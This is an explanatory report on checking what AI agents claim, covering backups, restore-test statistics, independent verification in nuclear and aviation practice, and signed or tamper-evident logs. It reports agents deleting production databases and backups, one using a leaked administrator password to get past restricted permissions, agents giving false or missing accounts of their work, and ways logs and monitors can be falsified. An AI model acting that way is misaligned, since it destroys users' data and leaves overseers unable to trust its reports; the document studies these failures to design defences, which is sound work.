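CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to keep offline, encrypted backups and to test them regularly in a disaster scenario. It also recommends keeping three copies on two types of storage, with one copy off-site (the 3-2-1 rule). Organisations should be able to restore data fully and partially, and to go back at least seven days. Backups need to be offline because of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *What's your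 data and systems backup plan?* explains that newer versions may find and infect every backup they can reach.

An agent with broad access can reach the same copies without malicious intent. The 3-2-1 rule specifies the number of copies, storage types and locations, but not which accounts can delete the copies. If one cloud login can delete all three, the rule offers little protection against an agent that has that login.

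Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, ran into a similar problem in February 2026 while using Claude Code to migrate infrastructure for the site DataTalks.Club. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a file recording which ones exist. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. With Grigorev's approval, the agent ran a command that destroyed the production database.

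The command also deleted the database's automatic snapshots. Kaya and colleagues write that the data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. The statement "a backup exists" would have been true just before the command ran, but the command made it false for every copy Grigorev could reach. At PocketOS, the agent's request likewise deleted the backups along with the volume. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, reports that he now exports copies to storage that neither the database nor Terraform manages.

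### What a series of successful tests proves

Suppose each restore has the same chance p of failing, and the results are independent. The chance that n tests all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Restores without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible | Time needed at one test a month |
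|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 60 | 5% | 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | 25 years |

The 22% in the first row is an upper limit, not a prediction. If 22% of restores did fail, about one company in twenty would still see no failures in twelve tests. A single failure in the twelve would raise the limit to about 34%. When every test succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the limit, which is 25% for twelve tests and 5% for sixty.

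These figures assume that the tests resemble a real loss, but tests often don't. The tester may restore one small table during working hours with the original system still running. After a real loss, the company may need every database at once, the passwords may be on the lost server, and the person who knows the procedure may be asleep. GitLab's staging snapshots worked for their daily use, but that use didn't show how long moving the whole database back to production would take.

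Restore tests may also not be independent. One wrong version of an export program can make every copy fail, so twelve restores on the same afternoon reveal little more about that risk than one does. Old successes lose their value when something changes. If the company upgrades its database after eleven good tests, the twelfth may be the only one that provides evidence about the current setup.

### Agents working near backups

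Kaya and colleagues also measured what agents do to backups. First, without using a model, they ran a script that applied 22 typical mistakes to four database systems. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and system caused permanent loss of protected records, but none did with the minimum backup each vendor documents. The researchers present this only as a check that the vendors' instructions work. They took each backup immediately before the mistake, so no newer work was at risk.

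Agents then worked on ordinary tasks in a simulated shop, using nine database systems without special backups or restrictions. Protected records were permanently lost in 392 of about 3,900 trials. In 215 of these, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the original orders survived. The four main models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, were far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents, so the exact rates may not carry over.

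In 154 of the 215 cases, the user had asked the agent to tidy up the production database, listed the tables the application used, and told it to remove everything else. The backup wasn't on the list, so removing it followed the instructions literally. In the other 61, the task was to free disk space. The loss might go unnoticed for months because the shop works without its backup. Meanwhile, another agent could propose a deletion, relying on an old note that a copy exists.

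Restricting the agents' permissions helped protect the backup. On PostgreSQL, it reduced the trials with permanent loss from 59 to 22 out of 432, although the number that lost original records stayed at 21. But the restriction works only if the agent can't get another login. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Restricted agents saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24, and one agent used it to delete the backup table.

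Some systems keep a copy automatically. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and these snapshots reversed 82 of the 83 losses in Cassandra. ClickHouse can restore a dropped table, but by default only within eight minutes, so an agent's claim that the table can be restored would be false after that.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests how well agents recover from faults, using 36 business workflows and 36 fault scenarios. It pairs each run that contains a fault with a control run without one. This separates agents that recover badly from agents that couldn't do the task even without a fault.

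### When an agent says "a backup exists"

Suppose an agent at the coffee machine company proposes deleting a table of old orders to free space, and adds that a backup exists. Before approving the deletion, somebody should confirm the following:

| What to confirm | Evidence | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The copy contains the current version of the table | The copy's identifier and date, and its record counts compared with the live table | A person with read access to the backups, or a script the agent can't edit |
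| The copy will survive the deletion | The accounts that can delete it, and the provider's rules for backups of deleted data | The administrator of the backup storage |
| The copy will last long enough | Its expiry date, compared with how long a mistake might go unnoticed | The same administrator |
| The copy works | A restore test of this particular copy | An operator using an account the agent doesn't have |
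| The recovery would be good enough | The time and data age measured in the test | The person responsible for the orders |

The agent can help with tasks such as finding the copy or drafting the restore commands. But the operator should run the comparison on the restored machine and read the results there, because an agent's summary of the test would be another self-report.

All this is excessive for a scratch table that anyone could rebuild in a minute, and the person responsible for the data can waive it. For valuable data, a good general record of restores is seldom enough. In the earlier example of a $50,000 deletion, asking for approval was worthwhile if claims of reversibility were wrong more than 1% of the time. Showing that restores fail less often than that would take 299 clean tests. Restoring that table's backup takes one test and gives much more direct evidence. The company can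 also keep the restored table as a second copy until it is sure that the deletion was right.

If the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the operator should work out what to restore by comparing the database with the list made at backup time, because the agent may not give a usable account of the damage. In Kaya and colleagues' main trials, 739 runs caused damage, and at least 149 of these (20%) ended without a usable report of it. In 123 of those, the agent wrote no report, mostly because it had run out of turns.

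## What safety-critical engineering requires of an independent check

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation dealt with misleading status reports long before AI agents existed. Their industries have rules about what counts as evidence that a command worked, who may check it, and how to tell whether the check still works.

### The light at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as intended. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

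The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators mistakenly believed the valve had closed because a light in the control room showed that the signal to close it had been sent. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity.

The accident had other causes besides the light. Emergency pumps started automatically and would have prevented the damage to the reactor core even with the valve open, but the operators thought the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Still, the operators relied on the light and disregarded other signs of the leak.

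The same valve had stuck open a year before, according to the President's Commission, and the plant added the light in response. The light still did not show the valve's position.

A command and its effect generally need separate evidence. In the refund example, the tool call corresponds to the signal sent to the valve, and the payment provider's ledger corresponds to a reading of the valve's position. The refund function's reply is stronger evidence than the call but weaker than the ledger, since "success" may mean only that the function accepted the request. The check's designer should write down what would change if the command worked, then arrange to measure that.

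A second failure that morning shows that accurate evidence isn't always enough. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. No water was reaching the steam generators, because a valve was closed on each of the two lines. Two lights correctly showed the closed valves, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

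US rules now address both problems. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires applicants to provide a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed. For reactors of the Three Mile Island type, it also requires an indication of auxiliary feedwater flow. NRC's *Task II.D* records that the valve-position requirement also covered plants that already had operating licences.

The evidence can also come from a different physical effect. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or its pipe and pick up the noise of escaping steam. That noise doesn't depend on the command signal.

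The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) argued that separate valve position indicators had not brought the expected safety benefit in boiling-water reactors. The group had a financial interest in this conclusion, and Three Mile Island used another type of reactor. But the argument is reasonable in principle, because another indicator adds little if other instruments already reveal an open valve.

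### Who counts as independent

DO-178C is the main guideline for software on aircraft. A safety assessment outside the guideline first gives each piece of software a level, according to the worst effect that a fault could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many of the guideline's objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the developer of the item has to do the verification. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, gives these totals:

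| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument implicit in DO-178C. At Level B, a separate person must show that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the code complies with them, and that the tests exercise every statement in the code. A team could likewise accept an agent's own tests for a minor change but require separate tests for a change to a refund function.

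The exact numbers deserve less weight than the principle. Holloway and Graydon report that the experts who revised the guideline agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but did not agree on why, and agreed even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels. The table therefore reflects professional judgement rather than a measurement of how much independence a given risk requires.

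Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C relies on a separate process to ensure that the requirements are safe. A developer can follow the guideline and correctly implement requirements that are wrong. An independent tester who receives an incorrect 30-day refund limit will confirm that the code allows refunds for 30 days. Somebody has to check the limit against the company's policy.

A colleague who didn't write the code may still have the same manager and deadline as the person who did. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, therefore distinguishes three kinds of independence:

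| Kind | What it requires | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers didn't develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem | They work from the refund policy and the customer's request, not the agent's summary |
| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to examine and reports its findings freely | The agent's team can't choose the sample of refunds or edit the report |
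| Financial | The development organisation doesn't control the checkers' budget | The agent's team can't cancel the audit to save money |

NASA uses the same three criteria for its most important software. It set up a separate verification programme in West Virginia after inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger recommended independent checking. The NRC likewise requires a nuclear plant's quality programme to ensure that the organisation checking a job is independent of the one doing it.

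IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets how independent a safety assessor must be according to the system's safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how much risk reduction the system must provide. At level 1, an independent person may assess the safety of the design. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, and level 3 requires an independent department or organisation. At both levels, the stricter option applies when the design is new or complex, or when its developer has little experience with it. At level 4, the assessor must be an independent organisation.

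A second AI model used as a judge could satisfy some of these rules and still offer little protection. If the agent's team writes the judge's instructions, chooses which runs it sees and can switch it off, the judge has no managerial or financial independence. Its technical independence is also doubtful if it receives the agent's interpretation of the task.

### Tools whose output nobody checks

Software increasingly does the checking in aviation as well. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that a tool does not need to be qualified (shown to be fit for its intended use) if somebody verifies its output as DO-178C describes. This verification can combine human reviews with checks by other tools.

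If nobody verifies the output, how strict the qualification must be depends on the damage an error could do. The levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The first two rows below follow Rapita Systems, and the third comes from DO-178C itself.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
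| Miss an error, when developers rely on it to drop or reduce other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work reduced | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent that tests its own work would appear in this table twice. The agent belongs in the first row because it can put an error into the code, and its tests can miss that error. If the team also drops human review because the agent says it has tested everything, the tests belong in the second row. The agent's tests can't serve as the verification that excuses it from qualification unless somebody has checked them. Luo and colleagues found that only about half of the passes in agents' first checks were deserved, which is a good reason not to make an exception for agents.

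Qualifying the agent itself would be difficult, because the team would have to specify what it must do for every request it might receive and show that a fixed version does it. That is feasible for a file format converter but hardly for an agent that accepts any request in plain English, so verifying each result is usually more practical.

The tools that do the verifying then need checking too. FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, addresses a similar problem in an informational paper. For the four stricter qualification levels, a tool used to build or verify another tool also needs qualification if nobody verifies its output. The chain of checks has to end in a person's review or in something simple enough to test thoroughly.

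A fixed query that compares a refund claim with the payment ledger can serve as an independent check. To test the query, someone prepares six small ledgers. One contains the correct refund, and the others contain no refund, a queued refund, the wrong amount, the wrong order number or the same refund twice. The query should accept only the first. These cases cover the main ways the claim can be false, though they don't prove that the query is perfect.

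A transcript can contain almost anything, so an LLM judge has no comparably short list, and its fitness has to be estimated from a sample. By the same formula as for restore tests, a judge that catches 29 out of 29 planted false claims probably misses fewer than 10% of claims like those. Measuring its false alarm rate also requires a sample of true claims.

### Testing a check for hidden failures

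A safety device can stop working without anyone noticing. A broken smoke alarm is as quiet as a working one until there is a fire. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and they look for it with a proof test, which periodically makes the device do its job. A restore test checks a backup in the same way.

Three Mile Island had a hidden failure of this kind in the filters meant to trap radioactive iodine. They worked less well than designed, apparently because improper use before the accident had exhausted some of their charcoal. The President's Commission found that the NRC had waived the required filter test for one building and had never required one for the other.

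The average unavailability of a device is the share of time during which it is broken and nobody knows. For a device that develops hidden failures at a rate of λ per year, with T years between tests:

average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

About λT failures occur in each interval. On average, a failure happens halfway through and stays hidden for the remaining T/2. Multiplying λT by T/2 gives the average hidden time per interval, and dividing that by T gives the formula, λT/2.

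The approximation is a little too high when failures are frequent, because it counts new failures of a device that is already broken. The exact value for a constant failure rate is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT. With one hidden failure every two years, λ is 0.5:

| Time between tests | Approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 months | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| 1 month | 0.021 | 0.021 |

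Suppose a nightly script compares the refund agent's claims with the payment ledger and emails an accountant about any mismatch. One day its password expires, and a bug makes it treat the failed login as an empty list of claims. It finds no mismatches and sends no email, just as it would if every claim matched the ledger. If such a failure happens once every two years, testing the script yearly leaves the company unprotected about 21% of the time, and testing it monthly about 2%.

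To test the script, somebody uses a test account to enter a refund claim with no matching payment, then waits for the accountant to confirm that the email arrived. Running the script and reading its output would not be enough, because an email that was sent may not arrive. GitLab's backup errors triggered emails, but the receiving server rejected them.

A test finds only the failures it exercises. A test that plants a missing payment doesn't show whether the script would detect a payment of the wrong amount. Suppose the monthly test can reveal 80% of hidden failures, and the other 20% stay hidden until a full inspection every two years. The average unavailability is then about 11%, more than five times the 2% in the table. Most of it comes from the failures the monthly test can't reveal, so testing every week would barely help. The tester should vary the planted fault instead.

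### When separate checkers make the same mistake

If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims will get past both. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this kind of assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. This should make the system very reliable if the programs fail independently.

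Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

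But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 130. In one case, several programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision.

Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of multiversion programming, and his colleagues objected to the experiment. Critics said that its development process was less rigorous than the method required, that students had written the programs, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. More testing might have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently and had not claimed that multiple versions are useless.

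The reply is convincing on that narrow point, because one experiment can refute the claim that separate development guarantees independence. The experiment can't show how often versions written by professional teams would fail together. Les Hatton (1997) later used the same data to argue that a vote among three versions was still much more reliable on average than a single version.

Engineers often allow for shared failures with a simple model. Let q be the chance that one checker misses a false claim and β the share of its misses that come from a cause common to both checkers. Then:

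chance that both miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers misses from a common cause, which affects both checkers at once. The second covers the remaining misses, which coincide only by chance. With q = 10% and β = 30%, the first term is 3% and the second is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. Both checkers therefore miss about 35 of every 1,000 false claims, compared with 10 if their misses were fully independent.

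Adding a third checker with the same weakness does little to help:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Reducing the common cause from 30% to 10% with two checkers is therefore better than adding a third and leaving the common cause alone.

The checkers can fail together even if they share no particular misconception. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that it is enough for some cases to be harder than others. If m is the chance of missing a particular claim, and both checkers find the same claims hard, then:

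chance that both miss = (average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose 90% of false claims are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Each checker misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Each then misses 10% of false claims overall, and about 6.8% get past both. A false claim that depends on a record neither checker can see would be hard for both, however different they are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that they share many errors. On one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to have more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

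The 60% can't replace β in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens. It matters more for a vote, because two models that choose the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other, while different mistakes would at least reveal a disagreement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues (2025), reports that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. It also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies tested models that are now at least a year old, mostly on benchmark questions, so neither gives a rate for current models reviewing an agent's work.

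Using a different model is only one way to reduce shared errors. In Bai and colleagues' robot experiment, the judge ran on the same model as the agent but still caught most of the agent's false claims, at least on the tasks the researchers scored. This may be because the judge never read the agent's account. A payment ledger is even more independent of the agent, because the process that creates its entries has nothing in common with a language model's reasoning.

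A company can measure the overlap directly by giving both checkers the same 200 claims that it knows to be false and counting which ones each checker misses. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about 2 of the same claims. Seven shared misses would match the example with a 30% common cause, though with such small numbers the true overlap could be considerably higher or lower.

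### Where agents differ from valves and aircraft

The rules about separate evidence and unchecked tools apply to agents with little change, because they concern how a claim reaches the reader. The rules that depend on a stable design or a constant failure rate apply less well.

An agent's design changes often. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), developers who modify previously approved aircraft software should analyse what the change could affect, then do the verification the analysis calls for. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on the edited one, but replacing an agent's model can alter its behaviour on any task, and nobody can yet trace the consequences from the changed weights. The team should therefore repeat the whole set of planted cases whenever the model changes, and probably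 after a change to the instructions or tools. It may depend on the provider to learn that the model has changed.

Agents also don't wear out. The λT/2 formula assumes that failures occur at random over time, as when a valve corrodes. An agent that misreads the refund policy may do so from its first day, every time it gets a similar request. Testing it monthly on the same ten requests won't reveal a fault that only a different request triggers. IEC 61508 similarly applies probability calculations to random hardware failures but relies mainly on prescribed development methods to control design faults, including those in software. The formula is still useful for the passwords, storage and alerts around an agent, which can fail at unpredictable times.

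Unlike a valve in a proof test, a model can learn to pass a check if its developers use the results in training. It may learn to satisfy the check without doing the work, as OpenAI's model did when it wrote false word counts after its sentences. Planted cases should therefore stay out of the training data, and somebody should replace them regularly.

The last difference is economic. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost of verification over many years of flights, while an agent may produce hundreds of small results a day. For one result, a check is worth paying for when

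chance that the claim is false × share of false claims caught × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an agent's claims are false and a check catches 90% of those. The check is then worth up to 4.5% of the possible loss. For a $245 refund, that is about $11, which easily covers an automatic query but only a few minutes of a person's time. For a deletion that could cost $50,000, it is $2,250, enough to pay a separate engineer for a day or more. The calculation requires a price for the loss, and some losses, such as a death, have no generally accepted one. Aviation instead sets minimum requirements based on how severe a failure would be, and a company could do the same for an agent whose mistakes might injure someone.

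## Signed and reproducible records of what an agent did

An automatic check needs evidence that the model could not have written. The harness runs the tool calls, so it can supply this evidence as a provenance record, which is a signed or tamper-evident statement of what ran, with which inputs and outputs.

### A receipt for the refund

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools issues a receipt for every call. For the $245 refund, a similar scheme could work as follows:

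1. The model requests `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=245)`.
2. The payment tool runs the request and fills in a receipt with a number (say, r-58), the function's name, the order, the amount, the result and the time.
3. The tool calculates a short code from those fields and a secret key, and adds it to the receipt. The company keeps the key where the model can't read it.
4. The model receives the result and the receipt number, which it must cite in its final message.
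5. Before the customer sees the message, a program looks up r-58, recalculates the code, and compares the order, amount and result with the message. It also checks that the receipt belongs to this conversation.

If the agent never called the function, it has no receipt to cite. If it invents a receipt number, the program won't find a matching receipt, and the agent can't forge one without the key. If the function returned "queued, needs supervisor approval" and the agent wrote "has been processed", the program detects the mismatch and holds the message back.

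Basu tested the method on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. It caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Detection ranged from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented web sources. The 91% looks slightly too high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. An invented call has no receipt, so the method should catch every one. The program may sometimes have failed to match sentences with receipts correctly.

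The published design also has a gap. Its code protects the receipt's number, the function's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find different contents with the same value. The code doesn't protect the result count or the extracted facts, the fields the program compares with the message. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change "3 emails" to "5 emails" without invalidating the code. Including those fields in the calculation would fix this.

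A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie each receipt to the exact words of the claim, the passage cited for it and the steps that led to it. They tried 1,280 swaps, such as moving evidence from one run to another, and their program caught 1,275. When they kept the citation and the log as separate records, the check caught only 18% of swapped claims. Writing, checking and reloading a record took about 2 milliseconds in total.

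However, the program accepted all 16 claims that shared words with a genuine passage but weren't supported by it. A rule that counts shared words can't distinguish "the refund was approved" from "the refund was not approved". A stricter rule that looked for contradictions still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a separate test. Receipts are therefore most reliable for claims that a program can compare field by field, such as an amount or an order number.

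### Who should sign

Basu's method uses the same secret key to make and check a receipt's code, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable inside a company, but not for a customer in a dispute with the company. With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key for signing, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt. For the refund, this would be the payment provider, so neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the receipt. The provider would encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. In Figuera's tests, a receipt took up 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time. The tests used a local stand-in for the public log, so these figures leave out network delays.

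The main obstacle is that services have to take part, and Figuera reports that none had done so. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt, and a log that holds 20 receipts could return only 10, all of which would pass every check.

### Hash chains

A valid receipt doesn't show whether someone has deleted another one. A hash chain makes deletions and later changes easier to detect by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry:

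hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

where H is the hash function. In this example, the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $245 on order 1182 | start | a41 |
| 2 | Refund $80 on order 1190 | a41 | 7c2 |
| 3 | Email the customer about order 1190 | 7c2 | e90 |

Suppose someone changes the $80 in entry 2 to $800. Recalculating that entry's hash gives 3bd, which doesn't match the stored 7c2. If they replace 7c2 with 3bd, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still contains 7c2 as the previous hash. They can change that to 3bd too and recalculate entry 3's hash, which becomes 51f. All three entries are now consistent, and only someone who saved the old final hash, e90, can tell that the chain has changed.

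Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, therefore lets the checker supply the newest hash and the number of entries from a separate source. If the agent can write to that source, it can replace e90 there too. The company should send the newest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite, or to another organisation.

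In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing those at the last event. It also missed every case in which someone kept two versions of the log to show to different people. The complete system, which regularly publishes a hash on a public blockchain, detected all of these.

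Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Publishing a hash after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, at the prices the researchers assumed. They consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. With either method, the newest events remain unprotected until the next hash is published or stored.

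Using a secret key in the chain is another defence. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain exposed all 500 alterations by an attacker without the key. A keyed chain doesn't help if the harness falsifies the log, because the harness has the key.

### Logs that are false from the start

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a log since the harness wrote it, but the harness may have written something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the coding harness aider falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

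Dai and colleagues also kept a record outside the harness. A separate process logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own log. Events missing from the harness's log had been omitted, and events that appeared only there had been invented or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified logs.

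In a further test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The method found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented content wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, the rules would have wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs if they had allowed only the exceptions named in advance, so a company would probably have to adjust the rules to its own harness. Reading the log without the outside record worked much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of the altered logs on one set and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones.

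The outside record also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, had left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

In the hardest case, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The record of traffic with the model also contained the false result, but the record of programs run contained the test's real exit code, which exposed the falsification in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The outside recorder still misses some information. For example, it records the exit code of the last tool call in a run but not the output text, because the harness never sends that text back to the model.

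A company that runs the outside recorder could also falsify the outside record. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls and found that they matched the outside record exactly. Few companies have an outside record to compare. Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks by having language models read the source code, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

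A mismatch between a signed log and another record can have several causes. In an example from Zhao, a signed log contains three emails, but the mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside the logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A reviewer could tell which happened only if the mail server recorded which program sent each message.

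### Records of software and its tests

Suppose a coding agent has repaired the refund function and reports that the tests pass. The software industry already has a format for signing such claims as part of in-toto, a framework for recording each step in producing software. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), an in-toto statement identifies one or more subjects, such as a program file, and attaches a defined type of information to them. SLSA, a standard for build records, uses this format to record who built a program, with what settings and from which components.

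For the refund function, a build service outside the agent's control could run the tests and sign a record of the test command, the exit code, and the hashes of the code and test files. A reviewer who trusts the service can then tell, without rerunning the tests, that this version passed them. If the agent holds the signing key, the signed record is only another self-report.

A reproducible build reduces the need to trust the build service. Building turns source code into a program, and a build is reproducible if anyone using the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file. A second party can then rebuild the refund function and compare hashes. Even a small difference, such as a date stored in the file, makes the comparison fail, so developers have to remove such differences first.

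The same approach can confirm a benchmark score if the calculation has no randomness. Zhao published a script that exactly reproduces the output of a benchmark for detecting agents with excessive permissions. One set of rules scores 0.654 out of 1, compared with 0.601 for a rule that flags every agent. On one of the six data sources, a rule that looks only at the order of the entries gets a perfect score. The script confirms these scores, but they are weak evidence of how well the rules would work on a new agent. An agent's run is harder to reproduce than a score because the model may take different steps each time.

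Hardware attestation can provide evidence of which program is running on somebody else's server, which rebuilding the program doesn't show. The processor isolates the program in encrypted memory and hashes its code at launch. A verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old signature. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the approved version. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attestation took about 1.16 seconds for a processor and a graphics chip together.

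| Evidence about the refund function | What it shows | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed build and test statement | This version passed these tests on the build service | The build service and anyone who holds its key |
| Reproducible build | The program came from this source code | The second builder, and the makers of any build tools both builders used |
| Hardware attestation | The server loaded this program at launch | The hardware manufacturer, and whoever approved the hash |

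Even if all these records are genuine, the function and its tests can contain the same wrong refund limit. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating provenance as automatic proof that software is safe or meets its requirements.

Signing measurements also helps only if one party takes them and another checks them. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before each run. The simulation doesn't sign its measurements because the same process takes and checks them.

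### Attested AI evaluations

Hardware attestation can also support a published test score when the developer won't release the model and the auditor won't release the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had both parties load encrypted files into the protected environment without either seeing the other's. The environment ran the test and signed a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, test code and questions.

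The prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. Without protection, this cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip. The protected environment multiplied that cost by 2.2, bringing the total to about 48 times the cost of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics chips to reduce this to about five times. Newer hardware should help, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across several linked chips.

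The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Anyone relying on an attested score therefore has to check that the hash belongs to the version they are using. Attestation also doesn't correct flaws in the benchmark. An attested result on SWE-bench Verified would be genuine even though some of the benchmark's tests reject working code.

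Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. They can show mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without anyone repeating the calculation. But Basu reports that a recent system for agents takes minutes per query, and a valid proof doesn't show that the model's answer is true.

### When to use a record and when to read the state

The company should query the payment ledger to find out whether the customer's money is on its way, since even a genuine receipt may show only that the provider accepted the request. Similarly, rerunning the tests on the delivered version of the code is better than reading a signed result, as long as rerunning them is practical.

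A signed record is more useful in other situations:

| Situation | Why a signed record helps |
|---|---|
| A colleague changed the delivery address after the agent did | The current address doesn't show what the agent entered |
| The policy requires an identity check before a refund | The refunds table looks the same whether or not the check took place |
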